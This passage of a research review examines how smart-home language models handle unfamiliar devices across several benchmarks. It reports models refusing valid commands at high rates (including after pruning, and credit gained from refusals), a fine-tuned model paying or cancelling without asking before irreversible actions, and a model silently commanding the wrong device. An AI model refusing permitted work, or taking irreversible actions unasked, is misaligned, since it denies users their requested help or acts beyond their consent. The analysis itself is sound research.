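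On Google's seven functions, the version trained only on the new data scored 60.2%, about the same as the base model. To cover both lists with one model, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee trained another version on both sets of data. It still scored 76.5% on the new functions but scored 82.3% on Google's, 8 points below the version trained on Google's data alone. The largest drops were on maps, from 74.3% to 62.8%, and on contacts, from 90.7% to 80.2%.

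The combined version started from the base model and learned both lists at the same time, so its 8-point loss is not quite forgetting in the usual sense, where later training overwrites an earlier skill. Forgetting would show up if a developer took the version trained on Google's data and trained it further on the new functions alone. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee do not report this experiment. Smart-home companies would have to choose between these two ways of training whenever they add a device type to a model already in use.

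A little training data may restore some of the abilities that a specialised model seems to have lost. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. Its accuracy at function calling had dropped from 89.4% to almost zero. After the group trained it on 100 examples of searching for theorems, its accuracy on ordinary functions rose to 83.8%. So few examples about theorems could hardly have taught it function calling from scratch, which means most of the ability must have survived the mathematical training.

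FunctionGemma may not recover as easily. It is more than a hundred times smaller, and its problem is different. The specialised version still calls functions, but often the wrong ones.

### String: the same commands for every app

String is software that sits between a model and its apps. Each app is a text file that describes what the app can do, and the model uses every app with the same two main commands, `/open` to look and `/act` to do something. To check the weather, for example:

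1. The model writes `/open app:weather`.
2. String returns a short page with the app's actions: `find_city`, `current` and `forecast`.
3. The model can ask for help on an action to see its arguments.
4. The model writes `/act.current --latitude 37.57 --longitude 126.98`.
5. String runs the action and returns the temperature and wind.

A pet feeder could work the same way. The model would open `app:pet_feeder`, find an action called `dispense` and write `/act.dispense --portions 2`. The app's name, action and argument would be new, but the model could look them up, and the surrounding commands would be familiar.

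Song and colleagues argue that a model can therefore learn the interface separately from any one app. String handles web addresses, passwords and connection details, so the model only has to learn a small set of commands that stays the same when the apps change.

As a first test, they fine-tuned four open models on records of their own AI agents using String, including agents that ran a news site. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning on the same 20 tasks, some of which involved apps that were absent from the training records.

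| Model | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Tokens per task before | Tokens per task after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12 (60%) | 14 (70%) | 345.5 | 122.0 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 13 (65%) | 16 (80%) | 182.8 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17 (85%) | 17 (85%) | 419.2 | 201.5 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 16 (80%) | 18 (90%) | 200.2 | 43.7 |

Each task is worth five percentage points, so the test cannot measure smaller differences, and chance can produce larger ones. Gemma 4-E4B gained three tasks, the most of any model. Even if it lost none of the tasks it had solved before, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four.

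The success rates also reveal little about how well the models handle unseen apps. Song and colleagues' claim that the models cannot have succeeded by memorising an app holds only for tasks with unfamiliar apps. They do not report how many of the 20 tasks involved such apps or how the models did on them, so all seven additional successes could have come from familiar apps. The models had solved 12 to 17 tasks before fine-tuning, so they could already use much of String without having practised it.

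The fall in tokens is more convincing because it is large in all four models, ranging from 51.9% to 78.9%. Song and colleagues attribute it to fewer badly formed commands, retries and unnecessary looks at an app. Better-formed commands should also help with an unfamiliar app, since the format is the same. But the models may also have learned a terse style from the training records, which would save tokens without making them better at using new apps.

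### A fixed list or a reusable pattern

During fine-tuning, FunctionGemma may have learned a fixed list of seven functions from Google's data, while the larger models may have learned from String's records a pattern of opening an app, reading its actions and choosing one.

A uniform format is not enough to teach the pattern. FunctionGemma also writes its calls in one format, and Rezagholizadeh and Samiee kept that format for their new functions, yet the specialised version still did worse than the base model. More likely, the available functions have to change from one training example to the next, so that the model has to read the list. This would also fit the result in Trek-Robust, where a model fine-tuned on 100 different homes still beat its prompted version in new homes.

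Research on other software tools supports this explanation. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on tasks with 18 office tools, mixed with about 15,000 public examples that used many other tools. Its success rate with 17 unseen shopping tools rose from 74% to 83%. They did not train a version without the public examples, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from variety. In *OpenMobile-2*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a training environment with more than 110 phone apps and also concluded that a wider range of apps helps a model generalise.

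Kovalenko and Redchych also found that one learned behaviour transferred badly. In training, their model learned to ask the user before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting a calendar event, but with the shopping tools it paid, cancelled or requested a refund without asking 24 times in 547 tasks, compared with 7 before fine-tuning. They conclude that the model had associated asking with the names of the office tools. A home model could similarly learn to ask before it unlocks the front door, then open a new type of gate without asking. The overall success rate did not reveal this problem in the shopping tasks, and it would not reveal it in a home.

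The two studies also differ in model size, as the smallest model in the String test has about 15 times as many parameters as FunctionGemma. Kovalenko and Redchych trained three other models with 1.7 to 3.8 billion parameters in the same way. All three improved, but they reached only 35% to 54% with the shopping tools. A very small model may therefore be more likely to learn a list, even from varied data.

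Testing String properly would take many more tasks. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) offers a suitable design, which keeps the task the same and changes only the app. It covers 100 kinds of task in 52 Android apps. Eleven AI agents, which tapped and typed on the ordinary screens, averaged 38.7% on the original apps and 27.3% on the new ones. The new apps may be harder to use, but running the same tasks through String would show whether the gap shrinks when every app has the same commands.

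The fixed-list explanation would be easier to test. Researchers could fine-tune FunctionGemma on Google's same seven actions, but rename the functions in each example and add unrelated functions to the list. If the model's score on the fifteen new functions rose above the base model's 29.3%, the unchanging list would be the likely cause of the original drop. If the score stayed near 17.2%, the cause would more likely be the small number of actions or the size of the model.

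## SimuHome and SMH-Bench: general models without device-specific training

Fine-tuning on seven phone functions made FunctionGemma worse at fifteen others. Developers can avoid this by not fine-tuning. A general model can instead read a device's functions in the prompt, or look them up with a tool, when a request comes in. If a homeowner buys a pet feeder, only the device registry has to change.

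Recent tests suggest that general models handle simple commands well without device-specific training. The best ones handled 88% to 99% of these commands, depending on the test, but did much worse when they had to schedule actions or set up automatic rules. None of these tests compares new device types with familiar ones, so they do not show how much accuracy a general model loses when a device is new.

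### Looking up functions at run time

*SAGE* (Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. At each step, a language model picks one action, which can retrieve information, involve the user or change a device's state. The model then decides whether the action worked and what to do next. SAGE had a success rate of 75% on 50 difficult smart-home tasks, compared with 30% for other systems that used language models.

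Later tests use much the same loop. Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, gave 18 models a simulated home and a set of tools for exploring it. For the request "Set the living room air purifier fan speed to one hundred percent", a model might take these steps (simplified):

```
get_room_devices(living_room)                          air_purifier_1
get_device_structure(air_purifier_1)                   On/Off, Fan Control
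execute_command(air_purifier_1, On)                    success
write_attribute(air_purifier_1, PercentSetting, 100)   success
finish("The air purifier is now at full speed.")
```

If the purifier is off, the model has to turn it on before setting the speed. A model that gets a command wrong receives an error message and can try again. It can also search the documentation for a function it does not recognise.

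### Device types made of shared parts

SimuHome's devices follow Matter, an industry standard for how smart-home devices communicate and operate. Matter sorts related settings and commands into groups called clusters, which resemble Google's traits. A device type is a particular set of clusters. The table shows seven of SimuHome's 17 device types. It omits the cluster for basic product information, which all of them have.

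| Device type | Clusters |
|---|---|
| On/off light | On/Off |
| Dimmable light | On/Off, Level Control |
| Fan | On/Off, Fan Control |
| Air conditioner | On/Off, Fan Control, Thermostat |
| Humidifier | On/Off, Fan Control, Relative Humidity Measurement |
| Dehumidifier | On/Off, Fan Control, Relative Humidity Measurement |
| Robot vacuum | Vacuum Run Mode, Vacuum Clean Mode, Vacuum Operational State |

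A new device type may therefore be a new combination of familiar clusters. In ten of the 17 types, each cluster also appears in at least one other type. For example, a model trained on fans and heat pumps would already have seen every cluster of an air conditioner, including Thermostat, which heat pumps have.

Humidifiers and dehumidifiers have identical clusters but opposite effects, so even a model that knows the clusters still has to infer from the device's name which one will help when a room "feels sticky". A heat pump has no On/Off cluster, so a model that has learned from air conditioners to turn a device on first would send it a command it does not support.

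Apart from product information, robot vacuums and window coverings share no clusters with any other device type in SimuHome. A pet feeder would also need a new command, because none of SimuHome's clusters has one for dispensing food.

### SimuHome's results by type of task

SimuHome has 600 episodes, each with one request in one simulated home. They cover six types of task, with 50 possible and 50 impossible requests for each. A request can be impossible because the device is missing or already running at its maximum, or because the times in the request contradict each other.

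For most requests that can be carried out, the simulator checks whether the home ends up in the right state, so a model can pass with any sequence of commands that works, unlike in HomeBench. The model must also look up the devices in the room, so lucky guesses don't count. A language model judges the replies to impossible requests.

The table compares GPT-4.1 with the newer GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before it acts. All figures are percentages of episodes.

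| Task | GPT-4.1, possible | GPT-4.1, impossible | GPT-5.1, possible | GPT-5.1, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the home | 98 | 82 | 100 | 94 |
| Explicit command | 84 | 88 | 86 | 92 |
| Implied wish, such as "it feels sticky" | 44 | 44 | 80 | 50 |
| Action at a set time | 50 | 12 | 60 | 100 |
| Action when a device finishes | 46 | 34 | 72 | 92 |
| Two or more devices coordinated in time | 34 | 32 | 56 | 44 |

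The stronger models scored about the same on explicit commands. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that does not reason at length, scored highest on the commands that were possible to carry out, at 88%, completing one more episode than GPT-5.1. Reasoning helped much more with implied wishes and schedules, but it was slow. GPT-5.1 took an average of 79 seconds to carry out an explicit command, while GPT-4.1 took 23.

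GPT-4.1's low score on implied wishes is partly an artefact of the scoring. The model often told lights to change brightness gradually over two or three seconds, although its instructions called for immediate changes, and the simulator checked the lights before they had finished changing. When Seo and colleagues allowed three more seconds, the score rose from 44% to 62%.

### Error messages help, but schedules return none

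In more than 40% of successful explicit commands, the model first made an invalid call and then corrected it. Seo and colleagues conclude that the models were adapting to the error messages instead of relying on prior knowledge of Matter. This is encouraging for new device types, because a model that can learn a device's rules by making harmless mistakes does not need to know them in advance.

Models do not get this chance with scheduled actions, because the simulator confirms only that it has stored the schedule. If the command later fails, the model receives no error message. In a version of the simulator that reported such failures immediately, the model corrected 55% to 67% of them. Without those reports, asking the model to check its own work fixed at most 18.5% of the failures in schedules that depended on another device finishing, and none in schedules that coordinated several devices.

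A general model could therefore operate an unfamiliar device immediately but fail to schedule the same action for later, such as a pet feeder's evening meal.

A valid command sent to the wrong device also produces no error message. When a user asked GPT-4.1 to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that did not exist, the model sent commands to the living room heat pump instead, and they ran normally.

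### SMH-Bench: up to 135 devices

*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, tests newer models in larger homes. It has 1,100 tasks in seven categories. Half of the tasks are set in small homes, and a fifth are set in one home with 31 rooms and 135 devices of 17 types.

All 13 models were tested in two ways. In one, the prompt describes the whole home, including every device's state and functions, and the model answers once. In the other, the prompt lists only the rooms and devices, and the model must look up states and functions with tools. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the categories.

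| Model | Functions | Simple command | Several devices or conditions | Ambiguous request | Automatic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | In the prompt | 95.3 | 81.2 | 72.7 | 70.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Looked up | 94.0 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 64.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | In the prompt | 90.7 | 73.2 | 61.3 | 68.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Looked up | 93.3 | 81.2 | 91.3 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | In the prompt | 91.3 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 65.3 |
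| GPT-5.4 | Looked up | 94.0 | 78.0 | 84.7 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | In the prompt | 68.7 | 35.6 | 44.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Looked up | 69.3 | 45.6 | 72.0 | 21.3 |

These models handled simple commands about equally well whether they received the functions in the prompt or looked them up. A home system could therefore leave most of a long registry out of the prompt without losing much accuracy on such commands.

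*SMH-Bench* lists ambiguity among the main weaknesses of current models, but its scores support this mostly when the prompt describes the whole home. When they used tools, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled ambiguous requests almost as well as simple commands.

Automatic rules, such as turning on the stair lights whenever a sensor detects a person, were difficult either way, and no model got more than 71% of them right. Part of the difficulty has nothing to do with the devices, because the model has to write the condition in a strict format, including a seven-part code for any time of day. In one failed task, a model found suitable sensors but asked the user for confirmation and never created the rule.

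Another failure, leaving out required arguments, is closer to what one would expect with a new device type. In one case, a user asked to start heating a water heater. The model found the right device and looked up its `start_heating` function, which requires a mode, a quantity of water and a temperature, but it supplied only the mode, and the simulator rejected the call. Missing arguments made up 40% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's classified errors when it used tools, but only 5% of GPT-5.4's.

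Larger homes affected simple and complex commands differently. These are success rates in per cent when the models looked up the functions:

| Model | Simple, small homes | Simple, largest home | Several devices, small homes | Several devices, largest home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 96.0 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7 | 93.3 | 88.8 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 22.0 |

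The two large models could still find a single device among 135, but they often failed when they had to select several by a condition, such as all lights above 80% brightness. The small model lost accuracy on both kinds of task. The results for the largest home come from only 30 simple and 50 complex tasks in a single home, so unusual features of that home could account for part of the drop.

### Two real buildings

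*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) uses device lists from a real household and a real office that both run Home Assistant, a widely used home-automation program. Of the test's 116 control requests, 77 are possible and 39 are not. Many of the impossible requests name a device that only the other building has, so general knowledge of which devices exist is not enough to rule them out.

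None of the nine models had been fine-tuned for these buildings. Each request included the building's full device list, so prompts averaged about 28,000 tokens. A request counted as correct only if the model produced exactly the right set of actions. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Correct requests |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 95.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.1% |
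| Qwen3.5 2B | 62.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 50.9% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 33.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5 made one mistake in 116 requests. Gemma 4 12B, an open model that can run on a local computer, did nearly as well. A good model therefore has little room to improve on direct commands in these two buildings.

The small models failed in different ways. Qwen3.5 0.8B returned an empty list for every request, so its 33.6% score is the share of impossible requests. Qwen3.5 4B refused 56 of the 77 possible requests but got 20 of the remaining 21 right, so its main problem was refusing too often rather than grounding. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it includes a warning that acting on the wrong device is far worse than doing nothing. However, Qwen3.5 2B received the same prompt and acted on two thirds of the impossible requests.

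When models acted on impossible requests, 76% of their commands named a real device in the building. Software that blocks commands for non-existent devices would have let these through.

The same Qwen3.5-4B scored about 69% on SMH-Bench's simple commands and, with prompting alone, 55.5% in Trek-Robust's new homes. The three figures come from different homes, prompts and scoring rules, and Kasnesis and colleagues used a compressed version of the model. A general model therefore has no single score for device control.

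### HomeFlow: a small model fine-tuned in simulation

A fine-tuned model can still compete with much larger general ones. *HomeFlow* (2026), which uses the same simulator as SMH-Bench, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The model first learned from 15,000 simulated conversations that ended with the home in the right state. It then practised in simulated homes, with a reward for each step towards the user's goal and a penalty for invalid actions.

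The trained model completed 87.03% of 1,678 test tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 85.80%, a difference of 1.23 percentage points, or about 20 tasks. If the two scores came from independent samples, the margin of error for the difference would be about ±2.3 points, so this result does not establish which model is better overall.

The two models have very different strengths. The numbers of tasks in this table follow from the published percentages.

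| Category | Tasks | Solved by GPT-5.5 | Solved by the fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple command | 379 | 276 | 359 | +83 |
| Several devices or conditions | 540 | 487 | 430 | −57 |
| Ambiguous request | 279 | 263 | 253 | −10 |
| Conversation with several turns | 385 | 339 | 340 | +1 |
| Personal preferences | 95 | 75 | 78 | +3 |

The fine-tuned model's overall lead depends entirely on simple commands, where GPT-5.5 scored a surprisingly low 72.8%. Four of the other five general models scored between 88% and 94%, and *HomeFlow* does not explain GPT-5.5's low score. If GPT-5.5 had matched the best of those models on simple commands, it would have solved 77 more tasks and finished 57 tasks ahead of the fine-tuned model.

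HomeFlow also does not show that the fine-tuned model can control unseen device types. Its homes vary widely in layout and devices, but it mentions no device type held out of the training data. It lists support for more devices as future work, which would mean adapting to different manufacturers' protocols.

One example suggests that practice in the simulator improved how the model uses a device's description. A user asked for a "natural breeze" from an air conditioner that had no such mode. Before the practice, the model tried to set a mode called `natural` and failed. Afterwards, it looked up the available modes and chose `fan_only`. Checking the options first would also help with a new device, but one example is not enough to tell how often the model does this.

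### Hard tasks or unfamiliar devices?

A prompted model has had no device-specific training for any device type, so a low score may reflect a hard task rather than an unfamiliar device. GPT-5.1 carried out 86% of SimuHome's explicit commands but only 56% of its coordinated schedules, such as having a washing machine and a dishwasher finish at the same time. Both kinds of task involved ordinary household devices.

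High scores are equally hard to interpret, because a model may know common devices from pretraining. Claude Sonnet 5's near-perfect score shows that it can find the right entry in a long list of real devices, but not how it would handle a device whose purpose and functions it had never come across.

Scores for each device type would help, but none of these tests reports them, and the tests have too few tasks to make such scores reliable. SimuHome's 50 feasible explicit commands, if spread evenly over its 17 device types, would give about three per type. SMH-Bench's 150 simple commands would give about nine per type.

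A better comparison would pair an ordinary device, such as a humidifier, with an invented one that has the same number of functions and the same kinds of arguments. Researchers would place both in the same homes and write equally explicit requests for each. The difference between a general model's scores on the two devices would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of novelty.

Researchers could fairly easily use HomeFlow's simulator to test fine-tuned models by leaving one device type at a time out of the training data, as they could also do with HomeBench. The simulator picks each room's devices at random, so they could set the probability of an oven to zero before generating the training conversations. The first stage of training would be enough, since it already raised Qwen3-8B's overall score from about 32% to more than 82%, while the second stage took 96 processors over 95 hours.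 The score on ovens would show how much of that 50-point gain carries over to a device type the model wasn't trained on.

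## Why simple commands can fail while scores on complex commands scatter

In published results, a model's scores on single commands can fall when the device is unfamiliar, while its scores on longer requests barely change or even rise. One would expect scores on longer requests to fall more, because a request with six commands gives the model six chances to make a mistake.

Simple commands can fail while scores on long, complex commands scatter if the long commands mostly involve familiar devices, if their scores were already close to zero, if refusals earn credit, or if the test has too few long commands. Two experiments with familiar devices produced parts of this pattern, but the direct evidence for unseen device types is weak.

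### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each command right with probability p, and its errors on different commands are independent. Under exact match, it gets a request with k commands right with probability p^k. The table shows how this probability changes when p falls from 0.95 to 0.85.

| Commands in the request | Score at p = 0.95 | Score at p = 0.85 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
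| 1 | 95.0% | 85.0% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 90.3% | 72.3% | 18.0 |
| 3 | 85.7% | 61.4% | 24.3 |
| 6 | 73.5% | 37.7% | 35.8 |

The scores that Li and colleagues report for HomeBench are fairly close to what this formula predicts. Valid multi-device requests in the test set have 2.98 commands on average, so a model's score on them should be its score on valid single-device requests raised to the power 2.98. All the models below had four sample answers in their prompts.

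| Model | One device | Several devices, predicted | Several devices, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.0% | 30.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0% | 51.4% | 54.7% |
| o3-mini | 83.8% | 59.0% | 57.5% |

The formula can be badly wrong when a model is given no sample answers. Without them, DeepSeek-R1 got 65.67% of valid single-device requests right. From that, the formula predicts a score of about 29% on requests involving several devices, but the model scored zero. It evidently had trouble answering several commands at once, since it could control the devices one at a time.

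Errors can also cluster. If a request contains three commands for the same pet feeder and the model has misunderstood how the feeder works, all three will probably fail. If errors always clustered this way, a six-command request would lose 10 points, the same as a single-command request.

### One new device among familiar ones

The 36-point loss assumes that all six commands involve unfamiliar devices. Someone with a new pet feeder is more likely to combine a command for the feeder with commands for familiar devices, such as the lights and heating. If only one of the six commands involves the new device, the expected score falls from 73.5% (0.95⁶) to 65.8% (0.95⁵ × 0.85). This loss of about 8 points is slightly smaller than the 10-point loss on a single command.

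The loss grows with the number of commands for new devices, from about 15 points with two to 21 points with three. A test's score on complex requests therefore depends heavily on how many of the commands involve new devices.

Partial credit dilutes the effect further. If accuracy falls from 95% to 85% on one command in six and stays the same on the other five, average accuracy per command falls by only 1.7 points, and F1 would fall by a similar amount. Researchers could see the full 10-point loss by scoring the commands for new devices separately, even when they occur in a long request.

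### Scores that start near zero

A score that is already close to zero cannot fall much further. When the accuracy per command, p, drops by a small amount, the score on a request with k commands drops by about k × p^(k−1) times that amount. For six commands, this factor is 4.6 at p = 0.95, about 1 at p = 0.70 and 0.2 at p = 0.50. Below about p = 0.70, six-command requests therefore lose fewer points than single commands. For example, when p falls from 0.60 to 0.50, the score drops 10 points on single commands but only 3 points on six-command requests, from 4.7% to 1.6%.

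Many models in the original HomeBench experiments scored in this range. With four sample answers, Qwen2.5-7B got 0.49% of the mixed requests right, or about 20 out of 4,072. Even a device it could not control at all could have lowered that score by only about half a percentage point.

Newer models score higher, so their scores can drop further. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez report F1 scores on HomeBench's multi-device requests of 86.2% for GPT-5 mini and 89.9% for Grok 4.1, the latter with an optimised prompt. F1 is not directly comparable with exact match, but it can serve as a rough estimate of p. For o3-mini, an F1 of 85.57% on mixed requests, which average 6.21 commands, predicts an exact-match score of 38.0%. The actual score was 38.49%.

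By the same method, Grok 4.1's F1 corresponds to an exact-match score of about 53%. If its accuracy per command fell by 10 points, that score would drop to about 26%. A test of current models could therefore show a large loss on complex requests that would not have been visible in the older models' scores.

### Refusals that earn credit

HomeBench gives points for refusing impossible commands, so a model that refuses more often when a device is unfamiliar will lose points on valid commands and gain points on impossible ones.

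Suppose a model gets 90% of both valid and impossible single-device requests right. With an unfamiliar device, it refuses an extra 30% of requests at random. Its score on valid requests falls to 0.90 × 0.70, or 63%, while its score on impossible requests, which it should refuse, rises to 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 93%. If the test has equal numbers of each, the average falls by only 12 points, even though the score on valid requests falls by 27.

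Over-refusal may also be easier to see in simple requests. When GPT-4o had four sample answers, about half of its failures on valid single-device requests were refusals. Only 23% of its failures on mixed requests included a wrongly refused command, while 44% included overlooking or misreading something in the registry.

Results on mixed requests depend heavily on the metric. A model that refused every command would score zero on exact match, because each mixed request contains at least one command that the home can carry out. Its F1 would be about 50% if half of the commands were impossible. Qwen2.5-7B, which did try to control the devices, had an F1 of 33.23% on these requests with four sample answers.

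The way a model writes its refusals can greatly change its score. Without sample answers, GPT-4o had an exact-match score of zero on multi-device requests in which every command was impossible, but an F1 of 55.19%. It may have refused each request once instead of once per command, which would give an F1 of about 61% at this class's average of 2.3 commands per request. With four sample answers that showed the expected format, GPT-4o's exact-match score rose to 61.86% on the same devices and requests.

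It is uncertain whether unfamiliar devices make models refuse more often. The function-calling model xLAM refused more often when researchers replaced function and argument names with random strings, but the fine-tuned model that Masood and colleagues tested seldom refused when the registry lacked the information it needed. Whether a model refuses too often or too rarely probably depends on the model, its training and what is unfamiliar.

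### Too few complex requests

Scores on complex requests can rise or fall by chance when the sample is small. For a score of 60% on n requests, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/n). The table applies this formula to the number of requests in HomeBench's ordinary test set. The last column gives the margin for the difference in scores between two test sets of that size, such as one with familiar devices and one with new ones.

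| Class | Requests | Margin for one score | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | 6,187 | ±1.2 points | ±1.7 points |
| Mixed, several devices | 4,072 | ±1.5 points | ±2.1 points |
| Valid, several devices | 245 | ±6.1 points | ±8.7 points |
| Invalid, several devices | 97 | ±9.7 points | ±13.8 points |

A 5-point change would clearly indicate a real difference on valid single-device requests but not on valid multi-device requests. If the test with beds and pet feeders had a tenth as many requests in each class, the margins for a single score would grow to about ±19 points for valid multi-device requests and ±31 for invalid ones.

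Dilution makes the problem worse, because a smaller loss takes more requests to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 85% on single commands, a test needs about 140 requests with familiar devices and 140 with new ones. To have the same chance of detecting the fall from 73.5% to 65.8% on six-command requests with one new device, it needs about 550 of each. HomeBench, however, has 25 times as many valid single-device requests as valid multi-device ones.

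A model's answers can also vary from run to run. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B three times on the same requests, with some randomness allowed in its output. The result changed between right and wrong for 24.1% of HomeBench's valid multi-device requests and 18.4% of mixed requests, but for only 7.1% of impossible ones. Many of these changes cancel out in the average score. But if the only evidence that a new device caused trouble is a different result on a few complex requests, that difference could disappear when the test is repeated.

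### What happened when rooms were missing from the prompt

In one HomeBench experiment, scores on valid and impossible requests moved in opposite directions. A request involves at most 10 of a home's devices, so Li and colleagues tried to shorten the prompt by dividing the registry by room and giving a Qwen model only the rooms that seemed most relevant.

To choose the rooms, they compared the embedding of the user's request with that of each room's description by cosine similarity, much as LLMind 2.0 matches subtasks to functions. The prompt included the three most similar rooms, plus any others with a similarity above 0.5.

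The method usually chose the wrong rooms:

| What the prompt lacked | One device | Several devices |
|---|---|---|
| All the useful information about device states | 74.49% | 46.47% |
| Some of the useful information about device states | – | 46.65% |
| All the useful functions | 75.97% | 48.74% |
| Some of the useful functions | – | 45.04% |

For single-device requests, only about a quarter of prompts contained useful information about device states. The selection method was hardly better than chance, since picking three of HomeBench's twelve kinds of room at random would include the right one 25% of the time. For multi-device requests, only about 7% of prompts contained all the useful information about device states.

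Scores on valid requests fell, and scores on impossible requests rose. Li and colleagues plot these changes without stating their size, but their examples make clear that the model was refusing more requests of both kinds, not getting better at recognising impossible ones. When asked to set the balcony light to 50, it answered `error_input` because the prompt contained nothing useful about that light. It gave the same answer, this time correctly, when asked to pause a living-room media player that did not exist.

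In another HomeBench experiment, some scores on simple requests also fell even though the devices stayed the same. Giving Qwen2.5-7B one sample answer to a valid single-device request raised its score on such requests from 30.40% to 73.35%. When Li and colleagues then added samples from the other classes one at a time, overall performance improved, but scores on both valid and impossible single-device requests fell at some points. The researchers suggest that the samples confused the model because they showed requests and commands without the devices' states.

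### What pruning does to commands and refusals

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Amazon studied a different kind of damage, caused by pruning, which removes parts of a model's network. They pruned four Qwen models, fine-tuned each on about 50,000 examples to restore as much accuracy as possible, and tested them on three smart-home datasets, including HomeBench. The remaining errors therefore show which abilities are hardest to recover.

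Light pruning did little harm. For the three models that use their whole network for every token, removing 10% cost less than 0.6 points of accuracy in seven of eight combinations of model and pruning method. At 50%, the average losses for the four parts of a command were:

| Part | Loss in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Device | 24.2 points |
| Operation | 21.1 points |
| Value | 20.7 points |
| Argument | 14.5 points |

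Zhang and colleagues found that pruning hurt a model's predictions of the device more than those of the operation, and its predictions of the value more than those of the argument. The device and the value depend on the particular home, and both gaps widened with heavier pruning. But the gap between device and operation is only 3 points, and predictions of the value suffered slightly less than those of the operation, possibly because commands such as `turn_on()` have no value to get wrong.

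The order of these losses may differ for new device types. A pruned model retains operations such as "set" and "turn on" from its fine-tuning, but a pet feeder may need `dispense`, which the model has never used. Choosing the operation could then be harder than choosing the device, especially if the model tends to confuse new functions with familiar ones.

The effect on refusals was much larger. Before pruning, Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of the HomeBench requests it could have carried out. The table shows the results of pruning half of the network with two methods.

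| Pruning method | Possible requests refused | Impossible requests on which the model did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Angular, which removes whole layers | 56.2% | 86.8% |
| FLAP, which removes smaller parts within layers | 80.8% | 99.9% |

The FLAP model would have scored almost perfectly on a test made up only of impossible requests, although it could carry out at most one in five valid requests. Even on HomeBench's valid and impossible requests combined, excluding the mixed ones, it could score up to about 61%.

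Zhang and colleagues suggest that refusing is easier than writing a command, because a command needs the right device, operation and value. HomeBench's training data may also make a model more likely to refuse when it is uncertain, because the model is trained on the refusal far more often than on any one command. More than half of the single-device requests in the data are impossible and have the same answer, `error_input`, while each command is the answer to only a few requests.

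Pruning affected complex requests unevenly. On average across HomeBench and another public dataset, each additional 10% of pruning lowered scores by about 10.3 points on mixed requests, 7.7 on simple ones and 7.2 on valid requests with several actions or devices. According to the compound formula, the last group should have lost much more than simple requests.

The other dataset probably explains part of this. Of that dataset's requests with several actions or devices, 79.7% failed in all three repeated runs of the unpruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so pruning had little accuracy left to remove. On HomeBench alone, valid multi-device requests were generally among those that lost accuracy fastest under heavy pruning, as the formula predicts.

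An average can also stay flat while individual results change. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. When up to 90% of the experts were removed in steps, the average HomeBench score hardly changed over most of this range. Yet the model's answers to 24.9% of valid multi-device requests and 33.7% of mixed requests switched between right and wrong at some point. So similar average scores on familiar and new devices would not show that a model handles both the same way.

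The retrieval experiment and the pruning study support the explanation only by analogy, because neither varied the device types. In the retrieval experiment, the prompt lacked necessary information, whereas the registry normally lists an unseen device in full. Pruning damages the model, whereas adding a new type of device, such as a pet feeder, leaves it unchanged. The experiments show that a model that lacks information or has been pruned may refuse valid commands and gain credit on impossible ones, but not that an unseen device type is enough to cause the same effect.

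### Direct evidence from unseen devices and tools

A direct test would compare scores on familiar and held-out device types, separately for simple and complex commands. HomeBench comes closest, but it shows its scores for beds and pet feeders only as curves. Li and colleagues do not report a drop on simple commands or unusual scatter on complex ones.

The other smart-home tests do not compare simple and complex commands on held-out device types. Masood and colleagues give a single score for all requests in new homes, regardless of how many commands each contains. Each test example from Du and colleagues uses one function, so there are no complex requests to compare. *HomeFlow* separates simple from complex tasks but does not report scores for held-out device types. GPT-5.5's unusually low score on *HomeFlow*'s simple commands shows that a model can do worse on these than on complex tasks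 even when the test does not single out new devices.

Research on online services offers a better design. ToolBench, which Qin and colleagues introduced with ToolLLM, tests both single-tool and multi-tool requests with tools from new categories. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) used it to compare a model trained on single-tool examples with one trained on multi-tool examples. The models generalized better to new cases of the same kind of problem than to a different kind. Training on multi-tool examples even improved results on some single-tool requests.

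A model therefore seems to need to learn both how to use each tool and how to combine several calls. A home model's score on complex requests may depend on how many such requests were in its training data, as well as on whether the devices were. This is another reason simple and complex scores could change separately, but the comparison varied the training examples, so it does not measure the effect of a new tool.

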